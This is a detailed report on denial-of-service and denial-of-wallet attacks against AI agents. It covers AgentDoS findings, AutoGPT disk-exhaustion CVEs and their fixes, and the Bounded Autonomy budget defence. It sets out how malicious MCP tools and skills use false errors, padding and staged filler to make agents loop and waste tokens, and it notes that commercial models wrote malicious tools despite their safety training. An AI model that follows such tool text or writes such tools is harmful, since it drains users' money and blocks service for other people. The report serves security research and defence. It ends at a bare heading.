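AutoGPT had seven flaws, AgentScope six and Langflow four. AgentDoS found none in Quivr, Owl, Bisheng or TaskWeaver. By the time of the paper, 15 flaws had CVE numbers, all in AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI. Luo and colleagues had reported the others to the developers.

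The search took about six hours of processor time per agent and cost an estimated $44 per agent in language model fees, or less than $900 for all 20. Developers could afford to repeat it before major releases. An attacker who built a similar tool could also afford the search, and could run it on these agents because their source code is public.

### Comparison with an earlier tool

Several of the same researchers had earlier built AgentFuzz, which *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as the first fuzzer for injection flaws in agents. An injection flaw causes a program to treat text from a user as code or a database command. AgentFuzz also uses a language model to write and improve requests, and it found 34 injection flaws in 14 of the 20 agents tested.

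Luo and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on their 20 agents. To make the comparison fair, they gave it AgentDoS's list of operations and its method for detecting unresponsive agents. They also switched off parts of AgentDoS to see how much each contributed. Of the 38 flaws in the benchmark, AgentDoS had found 36 and the researchers had found the other two by hand.

| Version | Flaws found, out of 38 |
|---|---|
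| Full AgentDoS | 36 |
| Generic starting requests instead of tailored ones | 31 |
| Random choice of the next request to rewrite | 25 |
| No rewriting | 16 |
| AgentFuzz | 3 |

AgentFuzz did so badly because it looks for injection vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit once hostile text reaches the vulnerable line of code. To exhaust a disk, a request has to reach the line that writes the file and also make it write a large amount of data. AgentFuzz doesn't measure resource use, and in 30 of its 35 misses it reached the right operation but consumed too little. In the other five, it opened a new session for every request, so data that would have accumulated within one session never did.

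The version without rewriting found 16 flaws, more than 40% of those in the benchmark, using only the language model's first drafts. Those drafts were written to trigger a tool, not to maximize its resource use. These flaws therefore needed no refined attack, and heavy ordinary use might also trigger some of them.

### Harmless-looking requests and the wrong suspect

Unlike many attacks on agents, a request to download a file and summarise it contains nothing that a filter or a careful model could recognise as harmful, such as a command to delete a database. Luo and colleagues note that some developers instruct their agents to check code for malicious intent before running it. This check doesn't help when every step is legitimate and the harm comes from the amount of data. The attacker also doesn't need prompt injection, because the agent is doing what it was built to do.

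It can also be hard to tell who caused the failure. If stored data persists, an attacker can fill the disk almost to its limit and then stop. With the download tool described above, 33 files of 300 MB take up 9.9 GB of a 10 GB disk. The agent still works, but any later request to save a 150 MB dataset fails. An administrator who checks the last request before the failure finds an innocent user, while the attacker's requests may be days old and each looks normal.

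If users have to log in, recording how much each one has stored would expose the attacker, and limiting each user's storage would stop the attack before the disk filled. Neither measure works reliably if anonymous visitors can open as many sessions as they like.

The developers who responded to the reports mostly chose size limits, timeouts, quotas and stricter input checks. Luo and colleagues warn that strict limits can also interfere with legitimate work, since an agent that may download only a few files can't complete a large literature review. They suggest fitting the limits to the agent's purpose and not storing the same data twice, which would have stopped one page from being loaded a thousand times. They also recommend monitoring resource use and temporarily suspending storage if it looks abnormal. Suspending storage for everyone would still let the attacker stop other users from saving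 files, but suspending it only for the heaviest user would avoid this.

### What the tests could miss

The paper reports that AgentDoS found 94.7% of the flaws, but this is 36 out of the 38 in a benchmark made up almost entirely of its own finds. The two additions came from a random sample of 103 operations that AgentDoS had not flagged, which the researchers checked by hand. If the sample is representative, a similar proportion of the remaining operations also have flaws:

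(2,025 − 36) × 2 ÷ 103 ≈ 39

AgentDoS would then have found about half of all the flaws. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to about 135 missed flaws. Even so, a clean result is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Bisheng, for example, had no confirmed flaws but 27 operations that store data permanently.

AgentDoS is especially likely to miss slow leaks because it spends at most 20 minutes on each operation and gives up sooner if resource use grows by less than 20 MB in three minutes. The Codex crash reports accumulated at 4.9 GB a day, or about 10 MB in three minutes. At that rate they would have filled one of the study's 10 GB disks in about two days, but AgentDoS would have moved on to the next operation. The researchers also counted two sampled operations as impractical to exploit because the attack would take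 too long. In one, an agent called RAGFlow stored the model's short answers, and exhausting the resource would have taken more than 24 hours. A patient attacker could wait that long, and a busy public service might exhaust the resource through ordinary use.

AgentDoS also measures only bytes of memory and disk space. A request that created millions of empty files would score close to zero, although it could use up the inodes. The AgentDoS list of file operations covers Python's own functions for writing, but not commands that an agent passes to the operating system. If a coding agent runs a script that fills the disk, the writing happens outside the code that AgentDoS examined. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) discusses AgentDoS alongside attacks that increase the number of tokens a model processes. Luo and colleagues left those attacks out on the grounds that agents usually rely on outside companies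 to run their models.

Because every test starts with a request to the model, AgentDoS doesn't test other ways of putting files on the server. Langflow, one of the 20 agents, let anybody with network access to its server upload unlimited data without logging in, until the server ran out of space, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55450* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Langflow's developers fixed this in version 1.9.1.

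The small machines made some attacks easier than they would be on larger ones. On an empty 1 TB disk, the download attack would take about 3,334 files of 300 MB instead of 34, or 28 hours at 10 MB per second. For full-lifecycle flaws, a larger disk only makes the attack longer, and an attacker can shorten it by running several sessions at once. Disk size matters more for short-lived flaws, since a single request has to fill the whole disk before the agent cleans up. The choice of model probably matters less. A newer model than GPT-4.1 might be more or less likely to repeat the same download a thousand times, but once it makes the tool call, the same code stores the data.

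AgentDoS requires an agent's source code, so outsiders can't use it in its current form on closed commercial services. Luo and colleagues think the method could be adapted if a service's resource use can be inferred indirectly, for example from slower responses. The public files for *Autonomy Comes with Costs* include the 20 agents and the tools used for comparison. To limit misuse, the team shares AgentDoS itself only with researchers who apply and are approved, which also makes the results harder to check independently.

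One of the missed flaws was in SuperAGI. By default, this agent saves downloads in a working folder and deletes everything in that folder after each chat session. However, it didn't check file names, so a name that included the symbols for "go up to the parent folder" could place a file outside the working folder, where the clean-up didn't reach it. Security engineers call this path traversal, and they usually worry that an attacker will use it to read or overwrite other files. In SuperAGI, an attacker could use it to fill the disk over many sessions, because the misplaced files weren't deleted. AgentDoS didn't find the flaw because none of its requests used such a file name.

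SuperAGI had similar weaknesses elsewhere. OSV's *CVE-2025-6280* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes path traversal in the function that downloads email attachments. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-51475* (2025) describes the same flaw in the file upload function. Checking file names would fix each function separately. A storage limit on everything the agent's user account owns would have counted these files anywhere on the disk, while a limit on the working folder would have missed files written outside it.

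## AutoGPT Platform: a series of disk-exhaustion flaws and their fixes

AutoGPT had seven flaws in the AgentDoS tests, more than any other agent. The public records of these and several other AutoGPT flaws describe in unusual detail the limits the project had set and how users could get around them.

AutoGPT Platform is a server on which people build agents from ready-made parts called blocks. One block downloads a file, another takes a screenshot of a web page, and others edit video, read news feeds or send text to a language model. The user connects blocks into a workflow, where each block's output becomes the next block's input, and the server runs it. Each run, or execution, has its own directory on the server's disk, because a block often needs a file that an earlier block saved.

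Many people can share one server, so a workflow that fills the disk can stop everyone else's workflows. Once a user connects a loop to a download block, the server can repeat the download thousands of times without calling a language model. The model therefore cannot refuse, and the loop uses no tokens.

The table lists the main flaws. GitHub issued the CVE numbers and wrote the records, which other databases republish, including OSV and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Agreement between the databases is therefore not independent confirmation.

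| CVE number | What uses up the resource | Severity (out of 10) | Published in 2026 | Version recorded as the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32422 | Repeated downloads | 8.7 | June 18 | 0.6.63 |
| CVE-2025-32424 | Repeated screenshots | 8.7 | June 18 | 0.6.63 |
| CVE-2025-32392 | A video looped many times | 8.7 | June 18 | 0.6.63 |
| CVE-2025-32436 | Video and audio files kept too long | 7.1 | June 18 | 0.6.63 |
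| CVE-2025-32437 | Video files kept too long | 8.7 | June 18 | 0.6.63 |
| CVE-2025-32425 | Container logs | 5.1 | May 13 | 0.6.32 |
| CVE-2026-33232 | A temporary file for every request | 7.5 | May 18 | 0.6.52 |
| CVE-2026-33235 | Text templates that take too long | 7.7 | June 24 | 0.6.52 |

Small differences in severity scores don't mean much here, because GitHub used two versions of the standard scoring system. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33232* (2026), an attacker can easily exploit the temporary-file flaw over the network without an account, and the flaw affects only availability. GitHub rated the repeated-download flaw the same on all these points. These ratings produce a score of 7.5 under the older version and 8.7 under the newer one.

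### Small downloads in an unlimited loop

CVE-2025-32422 involves two blocks. One downloads a file, and the other goes through a list and passes on each item in turn. The download block had a time limit, but according to NVD's *CVE-2025-32422 Detail* (2026), the loop block could repeat any number of times and nothing limited the total space that the downloads took up. NVD gives the example of files of about 100 MB. On a connection of 10 MB per second, each one would take ten seconds, and 100 of them would fill a 10 GB disk:

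100 × 100 MB = 10 GB

100 × 10 seconds = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

A stricter time limit would hardly have helped, because the attacker would have had to use smaller files but could still have downloaded data at the same rate. Limiting requests per user wouldn't have worked either, since the entire loop runs inside one execution.

GitHub scored the flaw as exploitable without an account, although the description refers to a malicious user who builds a workflow. On a server that requires login, the attacker would presumably need an account. The raw record, reproduced in Glexia's *AutoGPT has a DoS vulnerability in FileStoreBlock with StepThroughItemsBlock* (2026), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that a working demonstration of the attack existed and that attackers could automate it.

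The screenshot flaw, CVE-2025-32424, can be exploited with the same loop. NVD's *CVE-2025-32424 Detail* (2026) describes a block that saves each screenshot in a temporary directory, again with no limit on repetitions or total space. If each screenshot takes up 2 MB, about 5,000 of them would fill a 10 GB disk. The server creates the images itself, so the attacker doesn't have to find or host large files, and a size limit on downloads wouldn't prevent the attack.

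Exploiting CVE-2025-32392 does not require a separate loop block. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50692 · Significant Gravitas · Autogpt* (2026) describes a block that repeats a video as many times as the user asks and writes the result to disk as one file. A 50 MB video repeated 200 times comes to about 10 GB. Checking the size of the input would not catch this, since 50 MB is a reasonable size for a video and it is the number of repeats that makes the output so large.

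CVE-2025-32394 is a flaw in the block that summarises text. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52845 · Significant Gravitas · Autogpt* (2026), 10K of input could make the server use 50G of memory. If both figures are in bytes, the memory used is about five million times the size of the input.

### Files kept until the workflow ended

AutoGPT deleted some of its temporary files too late. NVD's *CVE-2025-32437 Detail* (2026) describes a block that downloads a video to measure its length. The block kept the video until the whole workflow had finished, although it passes on only the duration.

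This could fill a disk even without an attacker. A workflow that measures the lengths of 100 videos of 200 MB each needs 20 GB if the server keeps every video until the end, but at most 200 MB if it deletes each one after measuring it.

CVE-2025-32436 is the same mistake in a block that adds a soundtrack to a video. NVD's *CVE-2025-32436 Detail* confusingly names the duration block as the block to repeat, then warns about a user who takes too many screenshots. Somebody seems to have copied these sentences from the other records. GitHub scored this flaw lower than the duration flaw, at 7.1 according to SecuriTricks' *CVE-2025-32436* (2026), although the descriptions are nearly identical.

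Deleting files promptly would help less with the soundtrack block because a later block may need the finished video. If a 200 MB video and a 10 MB soundtrack produce a 210 MB result, deleting the two inputs would cut the space per video from 420 MB to 210 MB. The total would still grow with every repetition, so this block also needs a limit on total space.

### Logs and temporary files outside the workflow

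The remaining two disk flaws involve files that the server writes for its own purposes. No limit on a workflow's directory would count them.

CVE-2025-32425 concerns AutoGPT's logs of what each workflow does. The platform prints these logs as ordinary program output, and when it runs in a Docker container, Docker saves this output on the host's disk. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-32425 Detail*, nothing limited the size of the logs, so heavy use would eventually fill the disk. If each run prints 50 KB, 200,000 runs leave 10 GB of logs, even if every run deletes its own files.

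OSV's *CVE-2025-32425* (2026) attributes the flaw to missing log rotation, the practice of starting a new log file when the current one reaches a certain size and deleting the oldest. GitHub gave this flaw the lowest score in the table, partly because it classed the attack as local, meaning the attacker already has access to the machine. That is hard to reconcile with the description, which states that many ordinary user requests are enough to fill the disk.

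An automated analysis on vuln.today describes a change that rotates AutoGPT's own log files at 10 MB and keeps three older ones, or about 40 MB for each kind of log. Docker stores its own copy of the logs separately, so this change alone would not limit that copy. Operators should also check that Docker's size limit is on.

CVE-2026-33232 is the easiest of these flaws to exploit. Anyone can download an agent from a public web address on the platform. For each request, the server created a temporary file, sent its contents and left the file on the disk. NVD's *CVE-2026-33232 Detail* (2026) lists versions 0.4.2 through 0.6.51 as vulnerable and warns that the database or other services would fail once the disk was full, making the platform unavailable to all users.

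None of the platform's limits on workflows could have prevented this attack, because it doesn't run a workflow. A per-user quota wouldn't apply either, because the attacker doesn't log in. Limiting requests from each network address would slow the attack, but someone with many addresses could get around the limit. Deleting the file after sending it removes the problem without inconveniencing anyone.

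Small files could also use up the server's inodes before its disk space. GitHub assigned this flaw three weakness classes, covering uncontrolled consumption, missing limits and incomplete cleanup.

### A sandbox with no time limit

CVE-2026-33235 affects a block that fills in text templates, for example by inserting a customer's name into a letter. The templates can also contain expressions, which the server evaluates. AutoGPT's server code is written in Python, where an expression can start from a harmless piece of text and reach internal parts of the program, so AutoGPT evaluated templates in a sandbox that blocked access to those parts.

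The sandbox did not limit how long an expression could run or how much work it could require, so even an expression that accessed nothing forbidden could overload the server. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33235* (2026), a user could enter an expression that consumed processor time and memory until the system hung or crashed and an administrator had to restore it.

The sandboxed block may have been safe against data theft and hostile commands, but preventing exhaustion requires limits on time and memory. A developer who saw the word "sandboxed" in the code might reasonably have thought the block was safe against exhaustion too. A disk quota wouldn't help here because the template needn't write any files.

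### Which version fixed which flaw

The records agree that version 0.6.52 fixed the temporary-file and template flaws. AutoGPT (2026) dates the release to March 2026, about two months before GitHub published the first of the two records.

The history of the other fixes is less clear. NVD gives 0.6.63, from June 2026, as the version that fixed the download, screenshot and media flaws. But most of the evidence suggests that the main fix came in version 0.6.32, eight months earlier:

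- Luo and colleagues cite a particular change to AutoGPT's code, number 57a06f70, as the source of the new limits on file and directory size. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32425* lists the same change among the references for the log flaw, which version 0.6.32 fixed.
- The October 2025 release notes for version 0.6.32, from AutoGPT (2025), include the item "Fixed various DoS vulnerabilities".
- OSV's *CVE-2025-32393* gives 0.6.32 as the fix for a memory flaw in the block that reads news feeds. Although the AgentDoS paper masks some digits of the CVE numbers, this one appears to be among its seven AutoGPT flaws, along with the five that NVD lists as fixed in 0.6.63.

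The June 2026 notes from AutoGPT (2026) list no fix for disk use or denial of service. This is weak evidence that no such fix was made, because the notes for version 0.6.52 also omit the two fixes in that version.

The later version number may only reflect when GitHub published the records. In AutoGPT's *Smarter Automation, Fresher Design, Open for Business* (2026), version 0.6.63 is the last release in a period that ended on June 10, eight days before publication. Whoever completed the records may have entered the current version as a safe choice. The October change may also have missed some blocks that 0.6.63 then fixed. Either way, any version from 0.6.63 onwards satisfies all the records.

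GitHub reserved the CVE number for the download flaw on April 8, 2025, more than 14 months before it published the record. Holding back details gives people time to update before attackers learn of a flaw, but many operators check CVE records to decide what to update. If the fix did arrive in October, their only warning for eight months was one line in the release notes.

### Ten workflows and a full disk

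With the change that Luo and colleagues cite, AutoGPT now rejects downloads larger than 100 MB, limits each execution's directory to 1 GB, and deletes the directory when the task is finished.

The directory limit provides most of the protection. The 100 MB per-file limit alone would not have stopped the attack in NVD's example, which uses files of about that size. With both limits, the loop can save ten such files before it reaches the directory limit. The directory limit can also cover screenshots and looped videos, as long as the server checks it while writing each file. If the server only measured the directory before starting each block, one very long video could still fill the disk.

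Deleting a task's files when it ends keeps them from accumulating, but the caps have to limit disk use while tasks are still running. If the server crashes mid-task, the deletion step may never run, so the platform should also look for abandoned directories when it restarts.

Even if all three measures work perfectly, they limit each task and not the machine. Ten tasks running at once may hold:

10 × 1 GB = 10 GB

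This is the size of the standard disk in the AgentDoS tests, and the operating system, the database and the logs also take up space. The attacker has to keep all ten tasks running, because each directory disappears when its task ends. A slow download or a long wait at the end of the workflow could keep them running.

AutoGPT limits simultaneous executions, but the limit is too loose to protect a small disk. The developers introduced it in October 2025 at 25 executions per user for each workflow, according to the version 0.6.33 release notes (AutoGPT, 2025). One user running one workflow could therefore take up 25 GB. Four workflows could take up 100 GB, and a second account would double that.

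To guarantee that the disk can't fill up this way, the operator has to limit the number of tasks on the whole server. The maximum is the disk space left after setting aside a reserve for everything else, divided by the limit per task. On a 10 GB disk with a 2 GB reserve, this gives:

(10 GB − 2 GB) ÷ 1 GB = 8 tasks

This guarantee wastes a lot of space. If a typical task needs only 50 MB, eight of them use 400 MB, and the server rejects a ninth task while more than 7 GB of the space set aside for tasks is free. An attacker can also block the service more easily, by starting eight tasks that do nothing. The server therefore also needs a per-user limit, so that one person can't occupy all eight places.

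Alternatively, the operator can allow more tasks and refuse further writes once free space falls to the reserve. This keeps the database working and lets the server handle many small tasks at once, but when the disk is nearly full, honest users' tasks fail along with the attacker's. This approach is probably better for a service whose users are mostly trustworthy, particularly if the server stops the largest tasks first.

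### Limits and useful work

Developers told Luo and colleagues that it is hard to balance security against an agent's ability to finish its work. AutoGPT's limits would be generous for a literature review, since 1 GB holds about 300 papers of 3 MB each. They are much tighter for video, which several of the platform's blocks can edit. At 5 megabits per second, a common rate for high-definition video, a 100 MB file holds less than three minutes.

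Luo and colleagues advise fitting the limits to the purpose. For example, an operator could give video workflows 20 GB each and run only a few at a time, while leaving the limit for literature reviews at 1 GB. This works if the operator decides which workflows get the larger allowance, because if users can choose, an attacker will label every workflow as video editing.

Luo and colleagues also suggest removing duplicate files, which saves space in a literature review because several searches often return the same paper. Deduplication would not stop an attacker who runs the server that supplies the files, because changing a single byte in each copy makes it look new.

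Some fixes don't prevent any legitimate task, such as deleting a video as soon as the server has measured its length, or deleting a temporary file after sending it. These should come first because they leave more room for the files people need.

When a task reaches its limit with files it still needs, an agent that gets a clear error could summarise the papers it has, delete them and continue with the next batch. But a workflow whose files are deleted only at the end can't free space along the way, so it must either fail or start with a larger allowance.

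AutoGPT has since relaxed at least one of its limits. Version 0.6.41 raised the upload limit to 256 MB, more than twice the download limit, according to its release notes. The platform also encourages people to keep files, with a new page that collects all the files agents create or use so that people can find and reuse them (AutoGPT, *Organize files, share your work, connect Discord*, 2026).

Deleting files after each task can't limit the files that users want to keep. Users can schedule agents to run unattended, and an agent that saves 200 MB a day would accumulate 73 GB in a year, perhaps without anyone looking at the files. In May 2026, AutoGPT (2026) added storage limits that depend on a user's subscription. These stop a forgotten agent's files from growing indefinitely, but the operator still has to compare the sum of all the allowances with the storage available, since a thousand users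 with 1 GB each could together use a terabyte.

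## Malicious tools that make an agent waste resources, and the Bounded Autonomy defence

The attackers described so far are users who send requests to an agent on somebody else's server. An attacker can also reach an agent through something it relies on, such as a tool, a document or a skill (a package of instructions and scripts for a particular task). The user then makes an ordinary request and pays for the waste. These attacks mostly use up model tokens, and therefore money, but some malicious tools lock files or take over processors.

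### How a tool prolongs a task

Many agents connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The program that offers the tools, called an MCP server, often belongs to an outside company or an unknown developer. The model reads the server's description of each tool and the result the server returns after each call.

An attacker who controls this text can make the agent repeat calls. The attacker can return a message that the work is incomplete and needs another call, or a false error that prompts the agent to try again. Legitimate services also split results into pages, require several verification steps and time out, so the repeated calls give the model little sign of an attack. The attacker can also return far more text than the task needs. The harness normally keeps that text in the conversation history and sends it to the model again with every later request.

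Contradictory instructions can have the same effect. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes a tool whose instructions require a follow-up step that breaks the connection the tool has just opened. The agent follows them, fails and starts again in an endless loop. The problem is worse in systems that rewrite and rerun failed code automatically, because nobody can intervene between attempts.

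Loops like this also happen by accident. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which a formatting tool failed on a corrupted value in a company's accounts. The agent made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour while trying to correct it.

### A correct answer at up to 658 times the length

A malicious tool can make an agent waste a lot of resources and still deliver what the user asked for. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the text that MCP servers show to the model and kept the tools' names and final results the same. The altered server led the agent through a series of stages, made it write long filler text at each one, and returned the real result only at the end. If the agent shortened the filler, the server requested it again. An automated search tried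 small wording changes and kept those that produced long runs with correct answers.

Spreading the work over several tool calls gets around the usual limit on the length of a model's response. In these tests the limit was 16,384 tokens, so an attack confined to one response could waste no more than that. An attack spread over six tool calls could waste up to 6 × 16,384, or about 98,000 tokens.

The researchers tested six models on 464 requests from two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL. The table includes the largest and smallest increases they found.

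| Model and task collection | Output tokens per request, normally | Under attack | Increase | Correct answers, normally | Long run and correct answer, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 times | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 times | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The figure of 658 is high largely because Mistral Large's normal responses are very short. Seed-32B wrote more tokens under attack, but its relative increase was ten times smaller because it normally writes more.

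A model needs graphics memory for the text it is working on. The malicious tools raised peak use of this memory from typically below 1% to between 35% and 74%. They also affected other users of the same hardware, as a normal workload running at the same time slowed down by about half.

Zhou and colleagues then tried several defences. A filter for improbable-looking text didn't work, because the malicious servers' text looked as ordinary as that of legitimate servers. Asking the model whether it should stop, or having a separate safety model judge the whole run, caught less than 3% of attacks. Safety models check for harmful content, and these runs contained none. Caps on tokens or tool calls limited resource use, but the attack adapted and used most of what the cap allowed.

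These tests used a simulated agent, tool results prepared in advance, and tasks that needed only one tool. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack in a working installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with real billing. The attack came as a skill of the kind that users install from a public registry.

The increases were much smaller, at 2.7 to 16.4 times the normal number of input tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 13,337 to 218,697 tokens at the strongest setting, which raised the estimated cost of a request from about 2 cents to 29 cents. DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed below three times its normal token use. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated cost rose from 19 cents to $1.01, and the model failed to return the expected result. These costs are upper limits, because they ignore the discounts that providers give on repeated text.

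The gap exists partly because OpenClaw's agents could run code. They wrote short scripts to generate the filler instead of writing it out, and Gemini never produced more than 1,273 output tokens. A normal OpenClaw request also already contained 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, including the descriptions of every enabled skill, so the same amount of waste gives a lower ratio. Most of the extra cost came from sending this material to the model again at each stage.

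Whether the user notices the attack depends on the interface. In one successful Gemini run, the attack added nine model calls, six tool calls and 56 seconds. A chat window may display the extra calls, but a terminal that shows only progress messages hides them. If the agent runs on a schedule, the attack may show up only in the logs and the bill.

### Paying for the same text again

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this repeated cost in *Persistent Billable State*. They describe a form of denial of wallet in which text returned by a tool stays in the history and the provider charges the victim for it on every later call.

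Let P be the number of tokens in the initial prompt, T the number that each tool result adds, and N the number of model calls. The first call includes no tool results, the second includes one, and so on. Leaving out the model's own responses, the total input is:

N × P + N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 × T

Suppose the prompt has 2,000 tokens and a malicious tool returns 5,000 tokens each time. Over ten calls, this gives:

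10 × 2,000 + 45 × 5,000 = 245,000 tokens

At $3 per million input tokens, that costs about 74 cents. Over 20 calls, it is:

20 × 2,000 + 190 × 5,000 = 990,000 tokens

This costs $2.97, so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the bill. With a benign tool that returned 500 tokens per call, ten calls would use 42,500 tokens in total and cost 13 cents.

A small experiment confirmed that a single bad result is enough to enlarge later model calls. Zhang and colleagues added about 400 tokens of padding to the first result in a document search and left the later results alone. In one session, the next three model calls contained 404, 407 and 404 extra tokens. When the harness removed the padding before the next call, the later calls contained no extra tokens and the agent still completed the task.

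The team could calculate a price for 69 larger attack sessions. These cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while normal sessions averaged 1.4 cents. An agent handling 1,000 requests a day would therefore cost about $820 under attack instead of $14.

The simplest remedy is to delete old tool results from the history, but agents often need them. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents whose old results were deleted succeeded only two times out of 12 with each of two model providers. When the harness instead replaced the results with short summaries of the facts, produced without a model, agents succeeded ten times with one provider and 11 with the other. Keeping the full results cost 21% to 36% more than these two methods on tasks designed to measure cost.

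Summaries don't limit how many more calls a tool can trigger, so Zhang and colleagues also had the harness check four limits before each model call: the size of the request, its growth since the previous request, the number of tool calls and the total cost. The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in replays.

They also stopped legitimate work. A fixed limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 normal workflows of 8 to 12 steps. Applying the limit only when the history was growing abnormally prevented those interruptions, but a cost cap of 10 cents still stopped seven of the workflows. In a separate test, the same cap interrupted nine of 24 workflows, each after the agent had completed nine of ten milestones, so the user paid for almost the whole task without getting the result.

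Few MCP projects include such limits. An audit of 95 randomly chosen public code repositories for MCP servers and related software found at least one of the four kinds of limit in 17 and a cost limit in only one. The maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit replied that limiting what goes back to the model is the job of the application that runs the agent. This is reasonable, because a tool server has no information about the user's budget or what else is in the history.

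### How Bounded Autonomy sets a budget

*Bounded Autonomy* also puts the limits in the harness, but divides a task into parts and gives each part its own token budget. It is meant for services such as customer support, where the operator controls the harness, the access to the model and the list of tools. The defence assumes that the attacker can falsify tool results, documents, database records and error messages, but can't change the budgets or bypass the Gateway, the component through which every model and tool call must pass. It also assumes that the systems that count tokens, enforce time limits and report whether a task is complete are reliable.

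Before the agent starts, the harness lays out the task as a fixed graph of subtasks. Each subtask has a list of permitted tools and a test for completion. For example, the harness checks the order record to see whether the agent has cancelled an order, because the model's statement or a tool's message could be wrong. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add new subtasks, because each one would come with a new budget.

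When a subtask ends, the harness replaces that subtask's conversation history with a short structured summary, so padding from a malicious tool doesn't stay in the agent's context for the rest of the task.

The budgets come from normal runs. For each training task, the researchers recorded the demand of its most expensive subtask, then took a level that covered 95% of the tasks. They raised this level according to how far it fell short on tasks left out of the calculation. If Y is the resulting estimate and q the amount that the subtask's first request might use, the budget is:

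B = 1.02 × the larger of Y and q

The harness grants this amount once, and retrying, restarting the agent or renaming the subtask doesn't renew it. However, Y is the same for every subtask in a given field, such as airline bookings, so a simple lookup gets about as much as the most demanding subtask. An attacker can waste whatever the lookup doesn't need without triggering the limit.

The Gateway enforces the budget by reserving enough tokens for the whole input and the longest allowed response before it sends a request. For example, if a subtask has 20,000 tokens left, the Gateway blocks a request with 6,000 input tokens and a response limit of 16,000, because it could use 22,000. If a request fits and the model uses fewer tokens than reserved, the Gateway returns the difference to the budget. Since no call can use more than its reservation, the total can't exceed the overall cap, even if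 several calls run at once.

Tool calls that don't involve a model use no tokens, so they have separate limits. In the experiments, each run was limited to 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds, and each tool call to 120 seconds. The Gateway also stops a subtask if it detects repeated identical calls or errors without progress.

A stopped subtask can continue by using tokens from a recovery fund, which holds 10% of the overall token cap. The harness rebuilds the agent's context from facts it has verified and leaves out suspect results. It allows three recovery attempts per run and never refills the fund, so an attacker can't get more tokens by provoking failures.

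### What the defence achieved

The researchers tested *Bounded Autonomy* on 127 simulated customer-service tasks, using Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agent had the same graph of subtasks but no token budgets, Gateway or recovery fund. The table shows Qwen's results at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task without the defence | With the defence | Effect of the defence on task success |
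|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Context growth: 128 KiB of added text, up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| Oversized output: 512 KiB of padding in one tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Induced retries: up to four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The defence worked best against oversized output, cutting token use by 77%. An oversized result adds roughly 100,000 tokens to the next request, so the Gateway can refuse that request before anyone pays for it. DeepSeek's token use fell by a similar proportion, from about 720,000 to 186,000.

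Against context growth, the defence saved resources, but task success fell from 57% to 43%. A run with four injections may need more than the three recovery attempts, which could explain some of the failures.

The retry test is weak evidence for or against the defence, because four short error messages raised the unprotected agent's token use by only 22%, leaving little extra use to prevent. A loop of hundreds of retries would be a much stronger test of the budget.

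Most of the successes under attack depended on the recovery fund. Averaged over all intensities of each attack, agents completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the fund and 21% to 31% without it. A budget that only stops the agent would therefore protect the operator's money, but the attacker could still block most tasks.

The defence did little harm to performance on normal tasks. Overall success with Qwen was 76% with or without it, and with DeepSeek it rose from 83% to 86%. Results in individual fields varied more, but each field had few tasks. Qwen's five-point drop in retail, for example, amounts to about two tasks out of 39.

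The defence takes more work to set up than these figures indicate. The operator needs a graph and a completion test for each type of task, and must use normal runs to estimate the budgets for each combination of model and field. The defence suits a service that handles refunds all day, but it would be hard to set up for a research agent, because no database record can confirm that a literature review is complete.

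The tests also used attacks that didn't adapt to the defence. An attacker could try to stay just below each budget, as the *Beyond Max Tokens* attack did with simple caps. The separate limit of 400 tool calls also allows this. *OverServe* (2026) describes an attack that multiplies an agent's tool calls. The attack counts as successful only if the task still passes its checks.

### Tools with malicious code

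A tool installed on the user's own machine can waste resources without persuading the model to do anything. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, studied tools whose code does something harmful whenever the agent calls them. The code runs with the agent's own permissions to read and write files. Of the 13 harmful behaviours they tested, four make the agent less available:

- occupying the processor
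- occupying the graphics processor
- delaying the tool's response
- encrypting files that the agent needs

To find out how easily an attacker could produce such tools, the team had language models write them and automatically tested whether each one worked. Commercial models wrote them despite their safety training, at 1 to 3 cents per working tool. The team built 1,300 small malicious tools and hid copies of the harmful code in 5,727 real ones. They ran a sample of 130 altered tools by hand, and all still did their advertised job.

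VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, missed nearly all of this code. A combination of six scanners caught 92% of the small tools that took over the main processor but missed 85% of those that took over graphics processors. It also raised false alarms on 51% to 82% of harmless repositories, depending on their purpose.

Token budgets wouldn't catch these tools, because one normal-looking call is enough to start the code. A time limit on the call would end a simple delay. To contain a tool that leaves a process running in the background, the operator has to limit the tool's processor time and be able to stop all its processes.

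### What carries over to disk space

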